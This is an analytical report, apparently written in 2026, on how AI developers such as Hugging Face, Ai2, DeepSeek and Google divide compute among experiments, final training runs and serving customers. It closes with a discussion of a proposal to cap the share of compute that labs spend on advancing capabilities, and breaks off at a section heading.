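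Mid-training is a short stage after the main run. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, this stage adapted the model to long texts and to reasoning, and the long-text part used 100 billion tokens. Processing that many tokens at the main run's speed takes about 2,500 GPU-hours, so the mid-training ablations used enough compute to repeat the long-text part 18 times. A team has enough compute to test a short stage at full size, but not the main run.

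Hugging Face restarted the main run after 1 trillion tokens because of a bug in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits each layer of a model across several chips. The bug made the training worse without crashing the run. The standard ablations could not have exposed it, because their 1-billion-parameter model was small enough to train without tensor parallelism.

At the main run's speed, 384 chips process a trillion tokens in 2.7 days. The table's three days on 384 chips are therefore probably the discarded training, and the four days on 192 chips are probably the search for the cause. Hugging Face cites this kind of search as one reason to test every change beforehand, because the team can then check first whatever it hasn't tested.

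### One ablation, from question to decision

The standard ablation trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half, or 300 GPU-hours. For some tests, Hugging Face instead trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. It ran over 100 ablations in all, which used 115,200 GPU-hours. A hundred standard ablations would have used only 30,000, so the larger tests probably used most of the GPU-hours.

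One of the standard ablations was on saving memory. A language model uses many attention heads to draw on earlier text, and each head normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, this takes 4 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, and the amount grows in proportion to the text's length. Heads can use less memory by sharing keys and values, and Hugging Face tested how much they could share before the model got worse.

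Hugging Face compared six versions of the model, each with 32 heads. In one, every head had its own keys and values. In the others, heads shared them in groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sharing removes parameters, so the version without sharing would have been the largest and might have performed best for that reason alone. To keep all six at about 1.2 billion parameters, Hugging Face cut that version from 16 layers to 14 and the version with groups of 2 from 16 layers to 15.

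The versions with groups of 16 and 32 were clearly worse in training loss and on benchmarks. Groups of two, four and eight did about as well as no sharing. Hugging Face chose groups of four for SmolLM3, cutting the memory to a quarter. This was a fairly cautious choice, since groups of eight would have halved it again. The six runs together took about 1,800 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the main run's total.

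Software as well as compute limited what Hugging Face could test. DeepSeek had developed another way to save this memory, by compressing the keys and values, but Hugging Face's training program didn't support it.

An ablation can be useful even when the results don't change. Pretraining usually packs several unrelated documents into one training sequence, and Hugging Face tested a change that stops the model from attending to other documents in the same sequence. Loss curves and benchmark scores were the same on short texts, so Hugging Face adopted the change to speed up training on long texts.

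### From small models to a large run

An ablation at one size shows which method is better at that size. To predict what will happen in a much larger run, researchers train models at several sizes and fit a curve to their losses, often of this form:

loss = A × compute^(−b)

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope b, and researchers extend the line to the size of the planned run. Many fits also add a constant for the loss that no amount of training can remove.

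Suppose a lab planning a run of 10^23 FLOP has to choose between method X, which has a slope of 0.050, and method Y, which has a slope of 0.055.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with X | Loss with Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^19 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 10^21 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 10^22 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| 10^23 | 1.89 | 1.84 |

X is better in the two smallest runs, but the lines cross at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and Y is better above that. The ranking changes only when the method that starts behind improves faster with compute.

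Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to reject a change for large models if it hurts a small one, and to test it for longer before relying on it if it helps. This saves a lot of compute, but it would reject method Y and any other method that helps only at large scale.

Measurement errors can also make the prediction wrong. If the lab had run only the two smallest sizes and measured Y's loss at 10^20 FLOP just 0.02 too high, the fitted lines would have predicted a tie at 10^23. So labs confirm a prediction with a few larger trials, which use most of the experimental compute. In the example, the six runs up to 10^21 FLOP together use 2% as much compute as the final run, and trying both methods at 10^22 uses another 20%.

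*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data from different domains, trained about 7,200 small models with 30 million to 100 million parameters, at 0.2 to 2.6 GPU-hours each. It then trained 44 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. The small models took about 6,600 GPU-hours in total and the larger ones about 25,000. The reported results took 34,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought the project's total to 51,000.

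Loss can also mislead when a lab is choosing data. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages, because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Hugging Face therefore ran benchmarks on every ablation as well, usually with 1,000 questions from each benchmark to save time.

### What Ai2 measured

Ai2 began publishing figures on the resources used in development to account for its models' environmental impact. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covered the institute's earlier OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the power draw of the eight GPUs in one server several times a second during each run, multiplied it by the number of servers, and added the data centre's overhead. They didn't meter CPUs, networking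 or other equipment.

Ai2's 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours, and its final training runs used 913, so development took about a third of the total. About 70% of the development energy went to models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the largest models Ai2 released, so small experiments again used a minor share.

The "final" runs include several models that Ai2 never released, which used 84 megawatt-hours. If those models count as experiments, the final runs' share of the energy falls from 67% to 60%. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. That figure is less reliable, because each H100 would have had to draw more than its maximum power to use the final runs' energy in the remaining 970,000 hours. The GPU-hour total may leave out a model that Ai2 trained on the LUMI supercomputer.

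For Olmo 3, a later family with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, development took far more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report these GPU-hours:

| Stage | All runs | Final runs | Final-run share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
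| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 17.8% |

The final run took a smaller share of compute in mid-training than in any other stage. A single mid-training run of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 14,500 GPU-hours, and Ai2 used enough compute on experiments at this stage to repeat that run more than 160 times. The choice of data mattered a great deal, and the runs were short enough that Ai2 could try many options.

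The total leaves out synthetic data, which Ai2 generated on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. Those chips do much less work per hour than an H100, so energy is a fairer comparison than chip-hours. The final runs used 16% of the energy that went into Olmo 3 when data generation is included.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development's share of the total to the number of training stages. A lab that only pretrains has one round of experiments to run, while Olmo 3 had at least six stages that each needed their own. They say development was previously about half of the total, but in the 2025 measurements it was half of *final training*, which is a third of the total, so the share rose more than they report.

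Extra stages can't fully explain the increase. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining compute, about twice the share of total energy that development used for the earlier models. Ai2 must also have tested more, or at larger sizes, in pretraining, the stage it already knew best.

The cost given in Ai2's technical report is much lower than the project's total cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 1,024 H100s running for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, the project's 8.3 million GPU-hours cost $16.7 million. The total paid for several models, but most of it went on runs that Ai2 didn't release.

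Whether a run counts as final can also depend on its result. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or 113,000 GPU-hours, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. If the model hadn't improved, that compute would have counted as an experiment.

### How Ai2's teams share the chips

Ai2 has thousands of GPUs for about 150 researchers, in clusters of 88 to 1,024 GPUs. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026), researchers ask for two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has. This may overstate the shortage, because people ask for more than they need when requesting more has no downside. Ai2 still has to decide which experiments run first.

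The old system let researchers set a priority for each job and protect it from being stopped in favour of another. Nothing discouraged them from choosing a high priority, so eventually every job that ran had one, and jobs with lower priorities got no time at all. Researchers also couldn't start a debugging job quickly enough for it to be useful. Some kept empty jobs running to have chips ready when they needed them.

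Ai2 then tried giving important projects their own GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever their project wasn't ready to use them, while other teams waited.

The replacement gives teams a share of GPU time instead of particular chips. Managers divide the time from the top down, before anyone submits a job. In Ai2's example, one research programme gets 70% of a cluster and gives half of that to one project, which is then guaranteed 35% however many other jobs are waiting. The scheduler uses these shares to order jobs. Each job gets a minimum running time, after which the scheduler can stop it to make room for others. That minimum time counts against the team's budget, so a team that submits an empty job now uses up its own GPU time.

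A Korean summary, *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), gives the results of a 30-day trial:

- Teams received 98% of the GPU time they had been promised, and the worst-served of 15 allocations received 90%.
- Nine in ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, compared with two hours before.
- Repairs that needed staff to step in fell by 74%, because jobs on faulty machines now end by themselves after their minimum time.
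- Jobs occupied 98% of the available GPU time, the same as before.

The new scheduler changed which work got done and how long people waited, but it gave Ai2 no extra compute, since occupancy stayed the same. The 98% delivery rate shows that Ai2 now uses its chips the way its managers decide, but the trial didn't measure whether those decisions led to better research.

Some users are worse off. Interactive sessions now have at most eight hours of protection, and large jobs can wait longer because the free chips are scattered across machines, a problem Ai2 hasn't yet solved. Scattered chips are most useful for small experiments, whereas the main Olmo 3 run needed 1,024 GPUs at once, as many as Ai2's largest clusters have.

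A company with more idle time can gain compute from similar rules. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video generation models, shares hardware between experiments, pretraining and customer requests. Each team has a reserved quota of GPUs. Other teams can borrow any that it isn't using, but the owner can take them back at any time. The system raised GPU utilisation, as Runway measures it, by more than 20 percentage points.

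### Why SmolLM3's share is so much higher

The table leaves out post-training, but that explains little of SmolLM3's 63% final-run share. If Olmo 3's count is limited to the same stages, pretraining and mid-training, its share rises only from 18% to 21%.

A better explanation is that Hugging Face had less to find out, because it had a working recipe from SmolLM2, its previous model, and used an architecture similar to Meta's Llama. It also had only about three months for the project. SmolLM3 therefore fits Denain and Wu's expectation that followers use a larger share of their compute for the final run.

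The main run was also long for such a small model. SmolLM3 trained on more than 3,600 tokens per parameter, compared with 45 in the standard ablation. Once a small team has settled its recipe, training for longer increases the final run's compute but requires no more ablations.

These figures are only roughly comparable with those for commercial labs, because the open projects count only the jobs they assign to one model or family. A company's R&D compute spending also includes idle chips, abandoned products and research that never contributed to a release, all of which lower the final run's share. The match between Olmo 3's 18% and the commercial estimates may therefore be partly a coincidence. The scale also differs, since all of Olmo 3's training and development used less than a twentieth of the chip-hours estimated for GPT-4.5's final run alone. But Ai2 has neither a large customer business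 nor a budget on OpenAI's scale, so experiments can take most of a developer's R&D compute without either.

Projects also build on earlier work that their published compute figures leave out. SmolLM3's table omits the experiments behind SmolLM2 and FineWeb-Edu, a dataset Hugging Face had built earlier. That work would have to add about 1.1 million GPU-hours, four times as many as the main run used, to bring SmolLM3's final-run share down to Olmo 3's.

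## DeepSeek and Google: serving customers from the chips that train models

Ai2 and Hugging Face can make a job wait until chips are free. A company with customers can't make their requests wait, because chatbot users expect answers to start within seconds. Demand also rises and falls over the day, so the company needs enough chips for its busiest hour and has spare ones the rest of the time. Experiments can use the spare chips, since a researcher can save a half-trained model, stop the job and resume it later. DeepSeek and Google both move chips between customers and research, and have disclosed a little about how they do it.

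### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage and prices it at $2 per GPU-hour:

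| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The pretraining figure is plausible. By the 6-FLOP rule, the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which works out to 35% of the H800's peak 16-bit speed over 54 days. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the run reached about 17% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed.

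The $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of creating V3 covers only the official training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its ablations of architectures, algorithms and data. V3 took two of its main design features from DeepSeek-V2, so DeepSeek had tested them before the period the table covers. In post-training, DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the table has no line for training that model.

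If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as the final runs at MiniMax or Z.ai, all the R&D compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $45 million. This range is only an illustration, because DeepSeek hasn't published its spending on experiments.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, almost 300 times the cost of the V3 training run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the servers last for years and DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, for trading as well as AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Training V3 would have taken 1.6% of the hours that 20,000 chips can supply in a year.

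### Serving by day, research by night

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published an article describing its serving system and reporting a theoretical profit margin of 545% (Pandaily, *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*). According to a passage of the article reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek serves customers from all its nodes (servers with eight H800s each) at the daytime peak, then uses fewer at night and gives the freed nodes to research and training.

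Over 24 hours at the end of February, DeepSeek used 278 nodes for V3 and R1 at the peak and an average of 226.75. These are the resulting chip counts:

| Use | H800s |
| --- | --- |
| Training V3 | 2,048 |
| Serving V3 and R1, average | 1,814 |
| Serving V3 and R1, peak | 2,224 |

At its busiest, DeepSeek needed more chips to serve its models than it had used to train V3. At $2 per chip-hour, serving cost about $87,000 a day, so 64 days of serving cost as much as V3's entire official training run.

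The same disclosure implies that DeepSeek's serving chips did arithmetic at about 60% of the rate that V3's pretraining achieved. DeepSeek's models read 608 billion tokens that day and wrote 168 billion. For 342 billion of the tokens they read, the system reused stored results from earlier requests, leaving 434 billion tokens that needed fresh computation. At 2 FLOP per token for each of 37 billion parameters, that is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. At that rate, serving would have needed about 102 days to do as much arithmetic as pretraining, but it took 61 days to use as many chip-hours.

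If the 278 nodes were the whole pool, the night-time reallocation freed an average of 51 of them for other work, or about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. Nine and a half months of that would equal all the chip time in V3's official training. DeepSeek couldn't easily have trained V3 this way, though, because a large run needs all its chips at once and most of the nodes went back to serving customers every morning. The spare hours are better suited to small jobs, and would be enough for about 30 of Hugging Face's standard SmolLM3 ablations a day.

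It isn't clear what DeepSeek meant by "all" its nodes. The 2,224 chips are about a ninth of the 20,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated. Either the estimate was too high or "all" referred to the part of the fleet set aside for these models. If DeepSeek had only 2,224 chips, V3's training took 14% of a year's capacity, not 1.6%. The higher figure would be close to the final-run shares at other companies, while the lower one would leave far more compute for experiments.

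DeepSeek also shifted some demand by charging less at night, which encouraged customers to hold non-urgent work until its chips were less busy. That discount is one reason its real margin was below 545%, a figure that assumed every token earned R1's full price. V3 was also cheaper than R1, and DeepSeek's website and app were free.

### One fleet for Search, Cloud, Gemini and DeepMind

Google has the same problem on a far larger scale, and many more groups need its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, of which perhaps 4 million were installed and running. Search, YouTube, the Gemini app, the self-driving company Waymo and the researchers at Google DeepMind all use this compute, as do outside companies that rent chips from Google Cloud.

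Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 3 March 2026 that half or just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year would go to its Cloud business. She said Alphabet adds up the demand from every business, asks what return each investment should bring, and tracks the results often enough to reallocate chips if demand turns out differently than expected (Alphabet, 2026). Google's own work runs mostly on TPUs, so the company can move capacity from one use to another.

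Epoch AI points out that Cloud's half of Google's compute also runs Google's own models, for companies that use Gemini through Cloud. The other half includes DeepMind, but also recommendation systems and other uses that have little to do with frontier models. DeepMind and its models therefore use more than half of Google's total only if Gemini requests inside Cloud take more compute than all the non-DeepMind work outside it. Epoch AI guesses that they take less. Its median estimate for DeepMind is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 40% of the 4 million running.

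The split of DeepMind's portion between training and answering users isn't public, but Google did once publish a split for the whole company. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) reports the energy that machine learning used at Google during one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each year, about three-fifths went to inference and two-fifths to training, with research and development counted as training. So even before ChatGPT, serving users could take more of a company's AI energy than training did. The figures are a poor guide to the split in 2026, though, because most of the inference then was for products such as Search and Translate.

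In August 2026, the case that Google Cloud was depriving DeepMind of compute looked strong. In the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) blamed Gemini's falling behind on poor compute allocation and the departure of many researchers. They estimated that Google was selling more than 20% of the TPUs it would ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rented. They expected Cloud to bring in almost $200 billion from TPU sales and outside AI customers by the end of 2027, whereas Gemini's annualised revenue was $12 billion in mid-2026.

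Kan and colleagues object most to the length of the contracts. SpaceX can take its chips back from Anthropic at 90 days' notice, but Kan and colleagues see no prospect that Google will take back the capacity it sold and return it to DeepMind. They put Google's chance of reaching the frontier again at zero.

That forecast failed in less than two months. Artificial Analysis reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that it scored Google's new model at 53 on its Intelligence Index at the end of September. That is level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of that class. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of AI research by AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google attributes Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

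Google gave no figure for the extra compute, which could have gone to experiments, the final run or both. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Alphabet confirmed in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, which suggests the compute went to the final run. The explanation has shifted since October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over DeepMind in August, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) in The News International.

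DeepMind could have gained compute while Cloud sold record amounts, because Google's total compute was growing so quickly. Alphabet's capital spending was $91 billion in 2025, and in March the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. In a made-up example, if Google's working fleet tripled from 4 million to 12 million H100-equivalents while DeepMind's share fell from 40% to 25%, DeepMind's compute would still grow from 1.6 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. Kan and colleagues may be right that Cloud won the dispute over how to divide the compute, but they were wrong to infer that DeepMind would have too little for a leading model.

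### When a smaller model is cheaper

Customers affect the final training run even before it starts, because the lab has to choose how large a model it can afford to serve. Adding the rules of thumb for training and inference compute gives the total over the model's lifetime, in which served tokens are all those the model reads or writes for customers:

total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × served tokens

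A smaller model reduces both terms, but needs more training tokens to perform as well as a larger one. The question is how many more. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted this formula to the results of earlier training experiments:

loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ parameters^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ training tokens^0.366

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens, so a lab can trade model size against training tokens without changing the loss. The table starts with a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which uses close to the least training compute needed to reach its loss. The other two models reach the same loss with fewer parameters. Compute is in units of 10^23 FLOP.

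| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total after serving 1 trillion tokens | After 10 trillion | After 100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 145.9 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 77.7 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59.5 |

Halving the model takes 2.6 times as many training tokens but only 30% more training compute, because each token takes half as much compute. The smaller model saves enough compute in serving customers to make up for the extra training once they have used 2.5 trillion tokens. Shrinking the model to 20 billion parameters takes more than three times the original training compute, so it is worthwhile only if demand is very heavy.

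Large companies do see demand this heavy. Kan and colleagues report that customers using Gemini directly through Google's API sent and received 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens takes a little over three days. Those tokens are spread over several models, and reusing stored results can reduce the compute needed for some of them. Even so, most of the lifetime compute of a flagship model for such a service will go to serving customers unless the lab keeps the model small or limits access.

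Actual training runs show this pressure. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table has 20 training tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V3 had 400 for each parameter it uses on a token and SmolLM3 had more than 3,600. Artificial Analysis notes that Google released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class for over seven months before Argon. Saving compute on serving could explain that gap, but it may have had more to do with disappointing results, since Kan and colleagues report that Google quietly cancelled a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in that period.

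Reasoning models further strengthen the case for small models, since each request takes more tokens. On Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemini 4 Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. If both models used the same amount of compute per token, Argon would need more than twice as much to generate its output. Google would then gain more than OpenAI from making its model smaller or training it to reach an answer in fewer tokens.

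The formula leaves out RL and assumes that the lab can find 16 trillion tokens as useful as the first 1.4 trillion. Two models with the same loss can also differ in ways customers notice, and small models tend to recall fewer facts. The lab also has to choose a size months before release, when it can only guess how many people will use the model. If it trains a 20-billion-parameter model and customers use only 1 trillion tokens, it has used almost three times the compute it needed.

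### Equal spending on training and inference

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, generalized from this kind of trade-off in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024). He argues that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference.

Suppose that cutting the compute per served token by 1% requires e% more training compute to keep performance the same. A lab that wants the lowest total cost should keep making that exchange as long as 1% of its inference bill is larger than e% of its training bill. It should stop when the two are equal, which gives:

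inference spending = e × training spending

Erdil thinks e is near 1, so a lab should spend about as much on inference as on training. If it spent ten times as much on inference, it could train its model for longer and save more on serving than the extra training cost. If it spent ten times as much on training, it could train less and recover the lost performance by using more compute at inference, for example by letting the model reason for longer before it answers.

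The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The lab can exchange training compute for inference compute at close to one for one, over the whole range that matters.
- It wants the cheapest way to provide a given performance to a given number of users.
- A unit of compute costs the same in both uses, and the lab can move chips freely between them.

The first assumption is only roughly true in the scaling formula above, where e rises as the model gets smaller. It is close to zero for the 70-billion-parameter model, about 0.9 at 35 billion and 2.9 at 20 billion. At the best model size, inference takes 0.2 times as much compute as training if customers use 1 trillion tokens, 0.9 times at 10 trillion, 2.5 times at 100 trillion and 5.8 times at 1,000 trillion. The two are therefore not always equal, but the ratio rises only about sixfold as demand rises a hundredfold, from 10 trillion to 1,000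 trillion tokens. This supports Erdil's weaker claim that the two should be of similar size.

The argument for an even split is about the training run of the model that customers use, so OpenAI's even division of compute between R&D and inference in 2025 matches it only if experiments count as training. OpenAI spent a little over $8 billion on inference that year, and GPT-5's final run probably cost less than $400 million, so inference probably cost at least 20 times as much as the final run. Experiments could arguably be counted, because a better method can make a smaller, cheaper-to-serve model as good as a larger one. But Erdil's one-for-one exchange rate comes from trade-offs such as model size against training length, and nobody has shown that it holds for experiments.

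Growth also raises the share of compute that goes to R&D under Erdil's rule, because a lab trains this year the models it will serve next year. If it expects inference to triple and sets this year's R&D compute equal to next year's inference compute, R&D takes 75% of this year's total. That is about OpenAI's share in 2024, and not far from Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. A fast-growing lab can therefore use most of its compute for R&D and still follow the rule over the lifetime of its models. Once growth slows, the same rule would move it towards an even split.

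### Shortages and usage limits in 2026

The third assumption, that chips move freely and at a constant price, was the hardest to defend in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

Anthropic's customers had noticed the shortage by April. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes outages and peak-hour usage limits that applied even to paying users. OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had chosen to risk buying too little capacity in advance. He argued that buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against that. Demand then rose faster than he had planned for, and annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter.

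OpenAI used the shortage to promote itself. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes a memo in which the company told investors that compute "is now a product constraint" and that Anthropic was on a "meaningfully smaller curve". OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A competitor's pitch to investors is weak evidence about Anthropic's capacity, but taekim also found that Claude often became unusable in that period.

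Anthropic introduced these limits in a half-year when it used less than a third of its compute to serve customers, so they don't mean that customers had displaced research. But that share is a six-month average, which doesn't show the daily peak. If customers used 30% of the chips on average and 60% (an invented figure) in the busiest hour, about 43% of the chips that usually did research would have had to stop doing it for that hour.

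Anthropic seems to have made a similar adjustment. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. DeepSeek did something similar in 2025, but it cut its night-time prices, whereas Anthropic rationed daytime use. Both measures let a company serve more people from the same chips, provided some of the work can wait. The usage caps suggest that Anthropic could not or would not take any more computing power from research at peak hours. It may have valued the research more than the lost business, or some of the research chips may have been in the wrong place or of the wrong type.

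Alphabet has more chips than any other company, but it was still short of them. Ashkenazi told the March conference that Google Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply, and that Alphabet can add only a limited amount of capacity within the same year. Until new capacity arrives, a lab that wants more chips for research has to divert them from serving customers or rent them from another company, as Anthropic did when it leased Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May.

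## A proposal to cap the share of compute used to advance capabilities

In 2026, labs were free to decide whether scarce chips went to customers or to research. In November, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed limiting that freedom. Labs would publish how they divide their compute, outside auditors would check the figures, and labs would then cut the share they use to make models more capable. The aim is to slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up.

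Several leading labs had already endorsed a slowdown in general terms. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that labs must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown later that month, according to ClawBeat's summary of an NBC News interview (2026, *Mark Zuckerberg rejects calls for industrywide AI slowdown*). But he has also suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to inference (Leicht, 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*), which is much the same as what the AI Futures Project wants labs to do.

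### Disclosure first, then the cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a lab first log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the person responsible. For a research job, the log would also list the code, the data and any further jobs it started. The lab would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use a mixture of AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would record idle chips separately, which would remove one of the ambiguities in Anthropic's prospectus.

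The proposal illustrates the result with two charts, one before any reallocation and one after. Both are invented examples, not measurements of any lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
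| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customers get most of the freed compute. Safety research gets only about 7 percentage points, although that nearly triples its share.

In a fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the figures every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. The reports would at first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. Later they would move to a channel with stronger legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

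These reports would combine final training runs and experiments in a single line. The public would learn how much compute a lab uses to improve its models, but not what share goes to final training runs.

### How a 15% cap could cost a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by a year. They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any of its details. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

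A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If a lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, it takes about 13 months for 15% of the new total to equal 66% of the old one. From then on, the lab's capabilities compute stays about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. For a lab like OpenAI, with half its compute in R&D and threefold annual growth, the lag is also about 13 months.

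This calculation assumes that progress depends only on compute. If researchers could keep working at full speed with fewer chips, the delay would be shorter. In Greenblatt's model, cutting compute by a factor of 4.4 while keeping labour the same makes software progress about half as fast. But the cap would also cover the inference that runs the AI systems doing a lab's research, so labour would fall too, and by more at a lab where AI does much of the work. The calculation also assumes that every lab near the frontier obeys the cap from the first day.

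The lab would still choose how to divide its 15%. Suppose final training runs had used a tenth of the original 66%, or 6.6% of the lab's total compute. The lab could keep them at 6.6%, leaving 8.4% for all other capabilities R&D, about a seventh of its former share. A capped lab might therefore release models trained on as much compute as before, while the methods behind them improved much more slowly.

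### Why the cap includes experiments

Limiting only the large training runs would be simpler, since they are few and hard to hide. Lifland objects that this would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the lab would apply all of them at once when a regulator allowed a run. Meanwhile, other developers could steal the unused methods or learn of them in other ways.

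Estimates for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that a limit on final training runs would have left about 90% of its R&D compute unrestricted. OpenAI could also have used the chips that trained its flagship model to run more experiments instead.

Amodei revealed in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had already delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Lifland is right, such a delay slows progress much less if the lab's experiments continue at full speed.

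Existing laws have the same gap, because they count the compute behind one model at a time. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. That total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used for exploratory research or discarded experiments.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in New York's RAISE Act. Under SB 53, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention experiments or synthetic data. Experiments on other models therefore seem not to count, and whether synthetic data counts is less clear than in Europe.

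A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP together use as much compute as one training run at the California threshold, but neither California nor the EU adds them up. The thresholds also don't limit how much compute a lab can use. A lab that crosses one has to assess and report risks, and can then train a model ten times larger.

### Which jobs count as capabilities work

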